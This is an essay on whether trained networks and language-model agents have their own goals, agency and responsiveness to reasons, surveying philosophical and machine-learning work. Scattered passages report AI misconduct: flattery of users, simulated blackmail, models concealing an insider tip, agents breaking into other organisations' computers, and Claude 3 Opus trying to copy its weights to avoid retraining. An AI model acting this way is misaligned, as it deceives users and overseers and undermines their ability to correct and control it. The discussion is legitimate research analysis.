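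The training objective is easier to misunderstand, because it is tempting to think that a network trained on a reward wants the reward. A very small network shows why this doesn't follow. It has no inputs and a single weight, w, and it moves right along a corridor with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), or else left. A coin lies at the right-hand end. The training program gives a reward R of 1 if the network reaches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. After a move to the right, the program applies a standard rule of reinforcement learning:

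w ← w + ηR(1 − p)

If w starts at 0, the network goes right half the time. With η set to 1, one successful trip raises w to 0.5 and p to about 0.62. A trip to the left earns no reward and leaves w and p unchanged. After enough attempts, the network almost always goes right.

The reward appears in the training program's rule, but the network can't access the reward or detect the coin. If someone moves the coin to the left-hand end after training, the network will still go right. It won't lose any reward by doing so, because there is no reward after training.

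A larger network with a camera might come to have a real goal, but the reward would not determine which one. As long as the coin is always on the right, a network that heads for coins gets the same reward as one that heads right, or one that has figured out how the scoring works and is trying to raise its score. Only the last has the reward as its goal. To tell them apart, a tester would have to move the coin or stop giving points for it.

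The same caution applies to large models. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users and encouraged some of them in dangerous ideas. According to the paper, the model had learned that positive responses bring rewards. But training could have strengthened the habit of flattery without the model learning anything about rewards.

### The designers' goals

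Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepts that machines can set goals for themselves but thinks that these are always sub-goals of something people want. Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn for itself which remarks are warning signs, and when the signs are unclear it may overestimate the risk of self-harm. But its workings alone can't explain why it errs in that direction. The explanation has to mention that the designers wanted people to seek help. Popa's reasoning can be set out as an argument:

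1. A machine's sub-goals serve the higher-level goals of its design.
2. People set those higher-level goals.
3. A goal that people set in this way belongs to them and not to the machine.

Popa concludes that even the goals a machine forms for itself depend on human goals, and applies the same reasoning to artificial creatures that could reproduce. A wild animal's goals of survival and reproduction come from its biology, whether or not the animal can represent them. The artificial creatures, by contrast, would reproduce because scientists had decided that this would serve their project, perhaps because it was cheaper than building each generation from scratch.

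Popa holds that machines can have minimal agency, having adopted the common core that Barandiaran and colleagues found in earlier definitions without their requirement that the norm come from the system. In Popa's view, machines lack the more advanced kind of agency, found in human adults, in which an agent pursues its own goals.

Popa's argument conflates a maker's purpose in making a thing with the goal that the thing has. Suppose a couple have a daughter so that someone will take over the farm. Their plan explains why she exists and why she can milk a cow, but it doesn't make running the farm her goal. If she comes to love farming, their plan doesn't make that love theirs.

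A trained network's goal can also differ in content from the goal its trainers had in mind. The people who trained the one-weight network wanted it to reach the coin, but it goes right whether the coin is there or not. Popa discusses a toy robot that is meant to entertain a child and learns to do so by running around the flat, until it knocks the child over. Popa argues that the robot served its intended goal but broke another human norm, safety, which its designers should have taken into account. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it shows less about what the robot was pursuing.

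A tendency that no one trained or asked for is not necessarily the system's own goal, either. *How to Count AIs* also cites simulations in which AI systems attempted blackmail when their goals conflicted. Since no one had trained or asked them to, the paper concludes that AI agents already "promote goals of their own". But no one wanted a network that goes right regardless of the coin, and it would be odd to credit that network with a goal for that reason.

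In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) are more sceptical than Popa. They distinguish basic agency, which is goal-directed action that responds to the environment, from autonomous agency, in which an agent directs its own life. They think bacteria have basic agency but neural networks don't, because networks optimise outcomes that people specified in advance and they can't adapt through experience.

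The point about experience may be true of a chatbot with frozen weights, but it is hard to reconcile with Voyager, which behaves differently later in the game because of the skills it has stored. The point about objectives is even weaker, because developers specify the reward in advance but not what the network ends up pursuing, and the bacterium didn't choose its objective either.

Formosa and colleagues hold that an autonomous agent must generate, modify and rank its own goals. It must have a decent range of options, unlike the man in the philosopher Joseph Raz's example, who is stuck in a pit and can only choose whether to drink a drop of water now or later. It must also be able to reflect on its values and revise them (discussed in the section on metacognition). Formosa and colleagues think current AI systems resemble people who grew up under severe oppression, because training has imposed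 their values on them and they cannot criticise those values.

This comparison is apt, but it counts against denying basic agency. Someone raised to believe that she must always obey her husband has had her values imposed on her. But when she cooks his dinner, she is still doing something, rather than having something happen to her. Oppression may have taken away much of her authority over her own life without taking away her capacity to act.

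### Manipulated people

Philosophers have studied goals supplied by others most closely through imaginary cases of manipulation. In one case by Alfred Mele, Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many other things more, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values and erase any that compete. Beth now loves her long days at work and approves of her new values on reflection. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are now alike in every relevant respect. If he is right, whether an agent is autonomous depends partly on how it came to have its values.

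Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) apply this to machines in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They think a robot would not be responsible for what it did even if engineers could give it consciousness, emotions and the ability to criticise its own values. In Mele's account, an attitude isn't authentically a person's own if it is compelled, unless they arranged the compulsion themselves. An attitude is compelled if the person's psychology prevents them from bringing about conditions in which they could lose it or greatly weaken it. Mele includes attitudes present from the start, such as fixed values that a devil gives someone when creating them.

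Hakli and Mäkelä argue that every robot has such attitudes, because even a robot that learns would do nothing without some initial motivation. Their example is the reward function in reinforcement learning, which they treat as one of the robot's attitudes. The one-weight network shows that this is a mistake, since a network can behave as it was trained to without having the reward among its attitudes. But they could make the same argument about whatever motivation training leaves in the network, which the network didn't choose and, with frozen weights, has no obvious way to remove.

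Other manipulation arguments aim to show that nobody is responsible for anything if the past and the laws of nature determine everything. Derk Pereboom describes four versions of a Professor Plum, who kills a woman called White for his own advantage:

- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain directly, pressing a button that makes his reasoning more selfish just before he decides.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly.
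- **Case 3:** Plum's family and community train him rigorously to reason this way.
- **Case 4:** Plum has an ordinary upbringing in a universe where earlier events determine everything.

Pereboom's premises are that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, and that no case differs from the next in a way that matters to responsibility. So Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic universe.

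Mele's zygote argument reaches the same conclusion in a single step. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, so she assembles a fertilised egg that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. The argument's premises are that Ernie doesn't act freely, and that nothing relevant distinguishes him from a man whose egg formed in the usual way in a deterministic universe. Mickelson thinks Ernie lacks freedom because he didn't create himself in the way that freedom requires, not because of determinism. That requirement would rule out freedom for trained networks and for everyone else.

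The corresponding argument about networks concerns the ownership of goals rather than responsibility:

1. If someone installs a person's goals without her consent, those goals are not her own.
2. Developers install a network's goals without its consent, and nothing relevant distinguishes this from the person's case.

The argument that a network's trained goals are not its own, because training is relevantly like brainwashing, may also apply to people. Evolution and parents give a child her first goals without asking her, and if that isn't relevantly different from training, people have no goals of their own either. Anyone who uses the argument to exclude networks but not people therefore has to show that training differs in an important way from growing up but not from brainwashing.

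### Training and growing up

One reply is to accept the parallel and argue that people's goals also come from elsewhere but are still their own, so training alone doesn't prevent a network from having its own goals. For example, a girl may love music because her father played Bach to her every night. If she now saves up for concerts and is miserable when she misses a lesson, that love is hers because it moves her, whatever first caused it. Philosophers call the equivalent response to Pereboom a hard-line reply because its defenders hold that even a manipulated Plum can be responsible if he meets all the ordinary conditions.

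The hard line seems to imply that Beth's devotion to philosophy is fully her own on the morning after the brainwashing. That is difficult to believe if the question is whether she deserves praise for her diligence. It is much easier to believe if the question is whether she acts, since she is writing a paper because she wants to.

Interference at the moment of action may be an exception. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that the direct manipulation in Case 1 undermines Plum's ability to act intentionally at all, not just his freedom. A prompt doesn't seem to be manipulation of this kind. It enters the network as input and has its effect through the weights, much as a soldier hears an order and responds according to what he knows and cares about. Engineers can also alter a network's activations directly while it is running, which is closer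 to pressing the button in Case 1.

The other reply denies the parallel, so its defenders must identify a difference. An obvious one is that developers have purposes and evolution has none, but parents have purposes too. Hakli and Mäkelä can't rely on this difference in any case, because they accept Mele's view that compulsion need not come from an agent.

They rely more on the possibility of change. In their example, the son of a tyrannical soldier grows up with his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years he begins to feel uncomfortable, examines his life and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do the same. A network with frozen weights certainly can't retrain itself. But the son's change of heart began with a discomfort he hadn't chosen either, and some human attitudes, such as the wish to avoid pain, are as hard to shed as anything in a network. The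 difference looks like one of degree, and it would shrink if a network kept learning.

Who controls the learning might matter more. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) gives an example of "wrongful brainwashing" in which the developer of Emma, an imaginary AI system, deletes any belief that conflicts with its plans for her, including her new belief that humans should not dominate AI systems. Emma's case resembles Beth's, because she already has convictions for someone to erase. The first stage of a real network's training is more like Ernie's case, because the network starts from random weights and has no earlier goals for the training to replace.

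Gudmunsen's thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* gives a more exact version of this reply, using the idea of a "causal source" from work by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. The causal source of an action is the earlier factor whose connection with the action is the most stable when other circumstances vary. For Gudmunsen, an agent is autonomous in an action only if the action's causal source isn't something that another agent did. Ernie fails this condition. If conditions on earth had been different, Diana would have built a different egg to get the same result, so the event follows her decision more reliably than it follows anything else. Ordinary parents don't have this kind of control over what their children do.

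Developers come somewhere between Diana and ordinary parents. If they test a model for politeness and keep training it until it is polite, its politeness depends on their wishes in a stable way, and would have appeared even with different starting weights or examples. A tendency they never noticed doesn't depend on their wishes in this way. The condition therefore implies, awkwardly, that flattery nobody asked for is more plausibly the model's own than honesty its developers worked hard to produce.

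Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues that a designed agent could be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories make such an agent much harder to design. Gudmunsen also suggests that evolving agents, instead of designing them directly, could leave their autonomy intact. Albantakis's animats show how hard it would be to remove the designer's influence entirely, since their wiring evolved but she wrote the selection rule herself.

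The parallel between training and upbringing is probably imperfect, because no parent can inspect a child's brain, restore last week's version and try again. This is a good reason to doubt that a trained network could be autonomous in the way an adult can, but not that it could act, since Beth acts despite a worse history than most networks have. Accepting this removes one obstacle to saying that a trained goal is the network's own, but the network must also have a goal. The one-weight network doesn't meet that condition, because it has only a tendency to go right.

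### One network under two prompts

It is hard to show that a network has a goal that doesn't come from its instructions. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and describes an identification problem. A language model's response depends on its training, its input and perhaps some randomness in the choice of tokens. If the input supplies an objective and the model pursues it, that objective already explains the behaviour, so the behaviour is not evidence of a further objective in the model.

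Suppose a city is considering a new bridge. A researcher runs one language model twice with the same frozen weights, asking it first for an article in favour of the bridge and then for an article against it. The model argues well on both sides. Someone who saw only the first article might think that the model wanted the bridge. But let G be the hypothesis that it does, and let F be the observation that it argues in favour when the prompt tells it to. A model with no view about bridges would also do as the prompt says, so F is about as likely either way:

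P(F | G) ≈ P(F | not G)

An observation that is equally likely whether or not a hypothesis is true is not evidence for or against it. The second article is a little more informative, because a model that strongly wanted the bridge might have argued against it badly.

Now suppose that all the figures in both articles are accurate. The opposed instructions can't explain this, because they have nothing in common except the bridge. A goal of not misleading readers is one of four possible explanations, and only further tests could distinguish them.

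| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The program around the model adds an instruction to use correct figures | Remove the instruction | False figures appear |
| Accuracy helps to persuade readers on either side | Set a task in which a false figure would help and nobody could detect it | The model uses the false figure |
| Training produced a habit of writing accurate figures | Give the model a draft in which someone else has put a false figure | The model leaves it there |
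| The model has a goal of not misleading readers | Make all three changes | The model stays accurate and corrects the draft |

Passing these tests would be good evidence that something in the weights organises the model's behaviour as a goal would. Passing one would not be enough, since training might have produced a separate habit of correcting drafts. The evidence for a goal gets stronger as the model finds new means to the same end in situations unlike those in its training.

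Shkolnikov would still object that the goal could have come from training, which this framework treats as an external source, like a prompt. The identification problem then becomes the earlier objection about history. Shkolnikov counts bacteria and the Venus flytrap as agents because persistent internal states and biological objectives organise their behaviour. Evolution supplied those objectives. A goal that persisted in a network's weights despite prompts opposing it would be much the same kind of internal state, and it is hard to see why coming from training should disqualify it when coming from evolution doesn't disqualify the flytrap's objectives.

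The identification problem is much more convincing as a warning about prompted goals, and Shkolnikov's experiments support that warning. Two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played Alpha, a trading system that buys shares after receiving an insider tip. Shkolnikov then asked whether Alpha had received non-public information, and measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer, "No", before any token was chosen.

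In one test the prompt told Alpha to maximise quarterly returns. When hiding the tip protected the profits, this instruction increased the preference for hiding it by 12 percentage points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen. When hiding the tip would forfeit the profits, the instruction should have made a system pursuing returns more honest, but it increased concealment by 3 points in Gemma and 4 in Qwen. The instruction apparently made the models behave more like a certain kind of trader without making them pursue that trader's goal. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because checks on whether the models had taken in the payoffs fell below the required standard.

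Another test concerned sub-goals. Some prompts gave Alpha the aim of keeping its gains and explained that naming the source of the tip would forfeit them. Others also told it to attribute the trade to public analysis. Adding this tactic increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Models may still be able to devise such a tactic themselves, but when they conceal the tip without being told to, they may be reproducing something in their training data.

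The problem is worse for language-model agents, because the surrounding program may be what keeps a task going. Shkolnikov proposes testing this by removing the program. If the model then stops pursuing the task, its persistence came from the program. If it continues, that proves little, because even a language model with no objective keeps producing text until it generates a token that ends the output.

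In several incidents in 2026, developers' agents took actions that nobody had authorised, including breaking into other organisations' computers. Fourie treats one system's deception during testing as anecdotal evidence of goals that no one had programmed. The incidents show that agents can adopt harmful means their developers never asked for, but they do not show that the agents had ultimate goals of their own. Shkolnikov points out that the objective in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face came from the prompt, and that the surrounding program kept the models working on it.

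Obedience is also poor evidence that a system lacks goals of its own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with objectives its developers don't share may still be helpful and compliant, because being helpful serves its own objectives. A model with a hidden goal of getting the bridge built might still write an excellent article against it if refusing would lead its developers to retrain it.

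## Responsiveness to consequences and to reasons

If a model argued well against the bridge only to avoid retraining, it would presumably argue less well once it learned that its developers had no plans to retrain it. Observers can therefore learn more from what a system would do if its actions had different consequences than from what it actually does. Some philosophers and computer scientists treat this responsiveness to consequences as what distinguishes agents from other systems.

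There are at least three grades of responsiveness. An electric door that opens when someone approaches merely reacts to a stimulus. A dog that begs at the table will eventually stop if the scraps stop coming, so its behaviour changes when the consequences change. A woman who is about to fry mushrooms but puts them down when a friend says they are poisonous is responding to a reason. She hasn't suffered any consequences, and she would also have put the mushrooms down if she had read the warning in a book.

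### Adapting when consequences change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) places the boundary of agency at the second grade. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if those actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become harder to please.

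Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

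If the mouse chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Changing q to 0.1 reverses these figures. Changing p to 0.25 also reverses them, because the mouse then usually slips in the opposite direction from the one it chose, so it should choose the direction opposite to where it wants to end up. If the mouse finds out about either change and starts going left, it meets the definition.

The same kind of experiment can identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenters hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, which suggests it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

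A failure to adapt is harder to interpret, because the system may not have noticed the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could learn of the change through repeated trials. Their proof that the method identifies agents correctly also assumes that agents always do what best serves their goals, which no real mouse or network does.

The thermostat fails the test because, if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) describe agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, which the thermostat seems to have as long as nobody rewires the heater. Kenton and colleagues' view implies that steering outcomes in one set of conditions isn't enough. But they add that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the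 thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

A single bacterium probably fails too. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't digest, and it doesn't learn to ignore them. A population might lose this tendency over many generations, if the bacteria that swam towards these chemicals left fewer offspring. Evolution therefore plays roughly the same role for the bacterium as the designers do for the thermostat. Anyone who is sure that a bacterium acts when it swims towards sugar will find the definition too demanding, but the definition's defenders can reply that the bacterium would keep swimming the same way however badly this turned out.

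The method can find different numbers of agents in the same program, depending on how detailed the model of it is. Many reinforcement-learning programs consist of a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which picks the action that the critic rates highest. In a detailed model of such a program, Kenton and colleagues find two agents, because the critic adapts to the rewards and the actor adapts to the critic. In a coarser model they find only one, and they regard both models as accurate. One could probably divide Voyager similarly, since it uses separate prompts to propose tasks, write code and check results.

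### A learner and its frozen copy

Freezing a network matters a great deal under this definition. Consider a program that repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B, and stores an estimated value Q for each. After every choice it receives a payoff r and updates the value of the action it chose:

Q ← Q + 0.5(r − Q)

A has always paid 1 and B has always paid 0, so those are their values. Then the payoffs swap.

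| Choice after the swap | Payoff | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A again | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

B now has the higher value, so the learner switches to it. However, a learner that always chose the action with the higher value would never have tried B, because the value of A would keep halving without reaching 0. The learner has to explore, for example by choosing at random one time in ten.

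If someone copied the program just before the swap and turned off updates in the copy, the copy would keep preferring A indefinitely, even though A now gives no reward. An observer could not have detected this difference from the two programs' choices before the swap. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the learner is an agent but the copy is not.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained network with frozen weights, like most deployed networks, is in general not an agent. They conclude that the training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different network in a different environment. If so, a deployed network could keep influencing people long after the agent that shaped it has stopped operating.

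This is a strange place to locate the agent if we want to know who or what is acting now. How much of the adaptation belongs to the training process is also unclear. When a thermostat's designers respond to a change in the heater, they are the obvious agents. The two-action program updates itself without anyone's help, so it is more plausible to credit the updates to the program, even though people chose the update rule and the payoffs.

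The habit of training a network and then freezing it may partly reflect how researchers think about learning. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the field for treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation. If learning is only a search for a solution, it can stop once the solution is good enough.

### Agency from a history of learning

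The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks that a frozen network can still be an agent, because agency depends on how the network came to behave as it does. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) begins with Fred Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are present, and learning connects this state to pecking because the state indicates pellets. For Dretske, the pecking is then an action, governed by something like the thought that there are red pellets in front of the bird.

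Butlin objects that this theory also counts image classifiers as agents. A network that learns to label pictures of pandas has internal patterns that indicate pandas, and training connects these patterns to the right label because they indicate pandas. Yet the classifier doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin therefore also requires the learning process to be sensitive to instrumental value, which is the value an output has because of what it makes possible later.

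Reinforcement learning can meet this requirement. Suppose a network playing a game starts in a hallway with two doors. One leads straight to a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game. The other leads to a room with a chest, and opening the chest earns 10 points and ends the game. A common method, Q-learning, updates the value of an action like this:

Q ← Q + 0.5(R + 0.9Q′ − Q)

Here R is the immediate reward and Q′ is the value of the best action available next. All values start at 0. The first time the network opens the chest, the value of doing so rises to 5. The next time it goes through the door to the chest, it gets no immediate reward, but the value of that door rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The value of the other door can never exceed 1, so the network comes to prefer the door to the chest because of the reward it leads to.

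A classifier can't learn anything like this, because its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Butlin's view also excludes the two-action learner, since neither A nor B changes the situation in which it makes its next choice. He says that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents. The two accounts therefore disagree in both directions:

| System | Kenton and colleagues | Butlin |
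|---|---|---|
| Thermostat alone | No | No |
| Two-action learner | Yes (inferred) | Generally no |
| Frozen copy of that learner | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Game-playing network, frozen after reinforcement learning | Generally no | Yes |

Butlin rejects the view that agents must remain able to learn, because he thinks that agents are things that perform actions and that an output is an action if it has the right kind of cause. On his account, a network becomes an agent gradually during training and remains one when training stops.

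On Butlin's view, two networks can therefore behave identically although only one is an agent. Engineers could record everything the game-playing network does and use error correction to train a second network to copy it. The copy would also choose the door to the chest, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because its training was never sensitive to where the doors lead. This is hard to accept if we want to know what the system is like now. But Kenton and colleagues have a similar difficulty, since the two-action learner and its frozen copy make the same first choice after the swap, and only one is supposed to be an agent.

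In 2022, Butlin applied the same reasoning to language models such as GPT-3. He argued that a model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent, because its predictions during training don't affect the text it sees next. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which can help language-model agents pursue goals over longer periods, according to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025). If a model's early steps in a task affect what it encounters later, and the training program scores the whole attempt, the training seems to have the sensitivity that Butlin requires.

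### Learning within a conversation

Suppose a language model with frozen weights plays the two-action game, and a program adds each reward to the transcript. If A stops producing rewards and the model tries B and then stays with it, the model has responded to new consequences without any change in its weights.

A follower of Kenton and colleagues could reply that the model's policy hasn't changed, only the transcript it responds to. As with Kagan and colleagues' classes, whether this is correct depends on what we count as the rule. It is correct if the policy covers the whole conversation. But if we count each choice as a separate occasion, as Kenton and colleagues do with the mouse's repeated trials, then what happens on earlier occasions changes how the model behaves on later ones. The same ambiguity affects the learner, because its rule for updating its values never changes.

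The model can still be an agent even though its adjustments exist only in its transcript, just as the hero of *Memento* is still an agent when he relies on notes and photographs.

A program can also make the adjustments outlast a conversation. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes a language-model agent that learns how a company's software works by changing a record and checking what else changes. If it edits an item's quantity and the total price also changes, it infers a rule connecting them. It adds, refines and deletes written rules as the software changes, while the language model's weights stay fixed. However, it does this only during a discovery stage. Afterwards it answers questions from the finished rules and can no longer experiment or adapt.

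Voyager seems to be more consistently responsive. If an update to Minecraft changed the recipe for a pickaxe, Voyager's old code would fail, the error message would enter the next prompt, and GPT-4 could write different code. The whole program adapts here, since the weights play the same role before and after the update. So learning within a conversation or a game gives us a reason to count a running system as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't make the stored weights an agent.

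### A threshold for individual agents

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want more than adaptation. They describe agents as systems that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent always depends on three factors:

- **Accessible history:** what this individual has learned and achieved, so far as it can still make use of it.
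- **Adaptive repertoire:** the ways in which it can interact with its surroundings, which it can extend or put to new uses.
- **External environment:** everything outside it, with the opportunities and obstacles this presents.

The agent's actions and goals must also change these factors. An agent must be able to form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack open food with a stone may go on to try cracking whatever else it finds. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't require consciousness or life, but they exclude single cells, whose reactions seem to depend entirely on cell type rather than on the individual cell's history.

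In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that language models were not yet agents, even with tools attached. One of their examples is Coscientist, a program in which GPT-4 searches the web, reads manuals, runs code and operates laboratory equipment to carry out chemical reactions. Its repertoire is fixed, and it keeps no memory of one experiment when it starts the next. The "generative agents" that Park and colleagues built in 2023 do have a history. They are characters in a simulated town, and a language model plans each character's day using a growing record of that character's experiences. Park and colleagues prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party, and some of the characters she invited changed their plans to attend. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that one could call these characters genuine agents within the simulation. They proposed combining this kind of memory with tools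 like Coscientist's, and expected that systems meeting their conditions might exist by the time their paper appeared.

They mention Voyager only as a step towards programs that make their own tools, but it fits their model well. It keeps a record of what it has done, expands its repertoire by writing new code, changes its environment through its actions, and proposes new tasks as it goes. They would probably object that it is confined to a game. They think simulated environments are too limited for developing unforeseen skills because the effects of every possible action are settled in advance. This seems a weak reason to deny that Voyager acts, since Voyager still has to discover those effects, and the laws of physics may settle the effects of our own actions too.

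Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also object that people prescribe what language models learn and how they learn it. This objection is about where goals come from, and it applies even if a model has its own history and repertoire.

### Recognising a reason

The two-action learner changes its behaviour only after losing. A notice that the payoffs had swapped would not affect it, whereas a person could read the notice and choose B at once. The person could also respond to facts that don't affect her payoffs, for example by avoiding B because its winnings come out of a charity's funds.

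Some reinforcement-learning systems are more like a person because they learn a model of their environment and use it to compare the likely results of different actions. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that we can reasonably describe these systems as acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of alternative actions as essential to agency. But such a system might only ever look for ways to get a reward. It would then have reasons to choose one way over another, but it could not treat anything as a reason to forgo the reward.

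John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of responding to reasons in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Their subject is moral responsibility, which requires more than agency does. They look at the mechanism that produces someone's behaviour, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge, and ask what it would do if there were a sufficient reason to act differently. The mechanism is strongly reasons-responsive if it would recognise such a reason and act on it in every case, and weakly reasons-responsive if it would do so in at least one possible case. Because the account concerns what would happen in other circumstances, it doesn't require that the person could have done otherwise in the actual ones.

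Weak responsiveness to reasons requires very little. A man who gambles away the rent every week, whatever his family says, is weakly responsive if he would leave the casino because it was on fire. For responsibility, Fischer and Ravizza settled on a moderate form, in which a person must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern that includes some moral reasons, but needn't always act on them.

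### Whether language models respond to reasons

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that current language models already meet the weak form to some extent. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. If a user asks for an opinion of a friend's mediocre novel, for instance, complete honesty may not be the most helpful response. She thinks no fixed set of rules could handle such cases, so a model has to weigh the considerations in context. She concludes that current reasoning models are emergent agents, but that genuine agents would also need a stable personality and lasting beliefs and intentions.

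She then asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons shouldn't respond to its own. That step needs more support, because a novelist can work out why a murderer in her book would hide the knife, and what would persuade him not to, without having any reason to hide a knife herself. A system may similarly be able to track a user's reasons without having reasons of its own.

Sekatskaya's better evidence comes from experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) on the language model Claude 3 Opus. In one set-up, the model had information about a new training objective and an opportunity to copy its own weights elsewhere. It tried to copy them in 35 to 80 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 percent when it lacked that information. The model's behaviour evidently depended on what it had read about the consequences. It is harder to tell whether the model treated the threat to its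 values as a reason or was continuing a familiar story about a machine in danger.

One way to test whether a model responds to reasons is to reverse the consequences of its actions and leave the rest of the story unchanged. When Shkolnikov did this with the trading system Alpha, the models didn't adjust as a trader seeking profits would. This is only weak evidence against responsiveness to reasons, because the models may not have taken in the new payoffs. Even the mouse in Kenton and colleagues' example can't adapt to a change it hasn't noticed.

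Citing work from 2024, Ward raises the related concern that language models may change their behaviour for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt. Newer models may be less sensitive to such features. This sensitivity would not show that a model fails the weak form of responsiveness to reasons, which the gambler meets despite ignoring nearly every reason he has. But it counts against the moderate form, because a model that stops for a good reason in one format and ignores the same reason in another doesn't recognise reasons in an understandable pattern.

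Another objection is that tracking reasons in text is not acting on them. Sekatskaya concedes that a language model can produce a deep analysis while remaining passive in execution. In animals, she says, the ability to start an action came before complex thought, but she regards this as an accident of evolution. She has a point, since a paralysed patient may be fully responsive to reasons and unable to act on any of them. But for Fischer and Ravizza, the mechanism that produces behaviour must respond to reasons, and we can learn little about that from a model's written analysis, just as we can learn little about whether someone smokes from their essay on the dangers of smoking.

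The objection is strongest against a chatbot, whose only behaviour is producing text. A language-model agent also writes commands that the surrounding program carries out. Suppose such an agent is about to delete a folder of old files when it reads that one of them is the only copy of a patient's medical record. If it writes "I should keep this file" and then deletes the folder, it has tracked the reason without acting on it. If it leaves the folder alone, it may have acted on the reason or just reacted to the word "medical".

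Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose that agency requires action that is grounded in beliefs and desires and whose causes can be traced. Here an experimenter could trace them by changing the message. An agent that recognises the reason should still spare the folder if the message is in another language, and should delete it if the message adds that the hospital has a backup. The experimenter could also edit the agent's written reasoning to mention a backup and see whether the command changes. If it doesn't, the written reasoning probably didn't produce the command, although an internal state that represents the reason might have.

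An agent that passed all these tests would meet the weak form at least as well as the gambler does. The responsive mechanism would be the language model together with the program that carries out its commands, because the model can't delete a file by itself.

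## Choice, determinism and random sampling

If the agent leaves the folder alone after reading about the medical record, that doesn't look much like a choice, whether or not the program has a random element. Without a random element, the agent would issue the same command every time it ran with the same weights and text, so it may never have been able to do anything else. If there is a random element, the agent might have deleted the folder, but only in the way that a die might have landed on another face.

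*A Chance for Attributable Agency* (Briegel and Müller, 2015) describes the same dilemma for a cat that seems to have pushed a book off a table. If earlier events made the fall inevitable, the cat apparently made no real difference to it. If they didn't, the fall was apparently due to chance rather than to the cat.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument supports the deterministic half of the dilemma. If determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and events before we were born. Neither is up to us, so what we do isn't up to us either. Like Kim's exclusion argument, this applies to people as much as to networks. But physics suggests the world is not deterministic, whereas engineers try to make computers run the same way every time. Someone who thinks choosing requires an open future could therefore see a difference between people and programs.

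### Whether an agent needs alternatives

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an action they could not have avoided. In one version of his example, a man is deciding how to vote, and a device in his brain will make him vote for the left-wing candidate if he is about to do anything else. He votes for that candidate for his own reasons, and the device never switches on. He had no alternative, but the vote still seems to be his own.

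An engineer could put a language-model agent in the same position by adding a filter that blocks any command to delete the folder. If the agent never issues such a command, the filter does nothing, so it can't explain the agent's decision to keep the folder.

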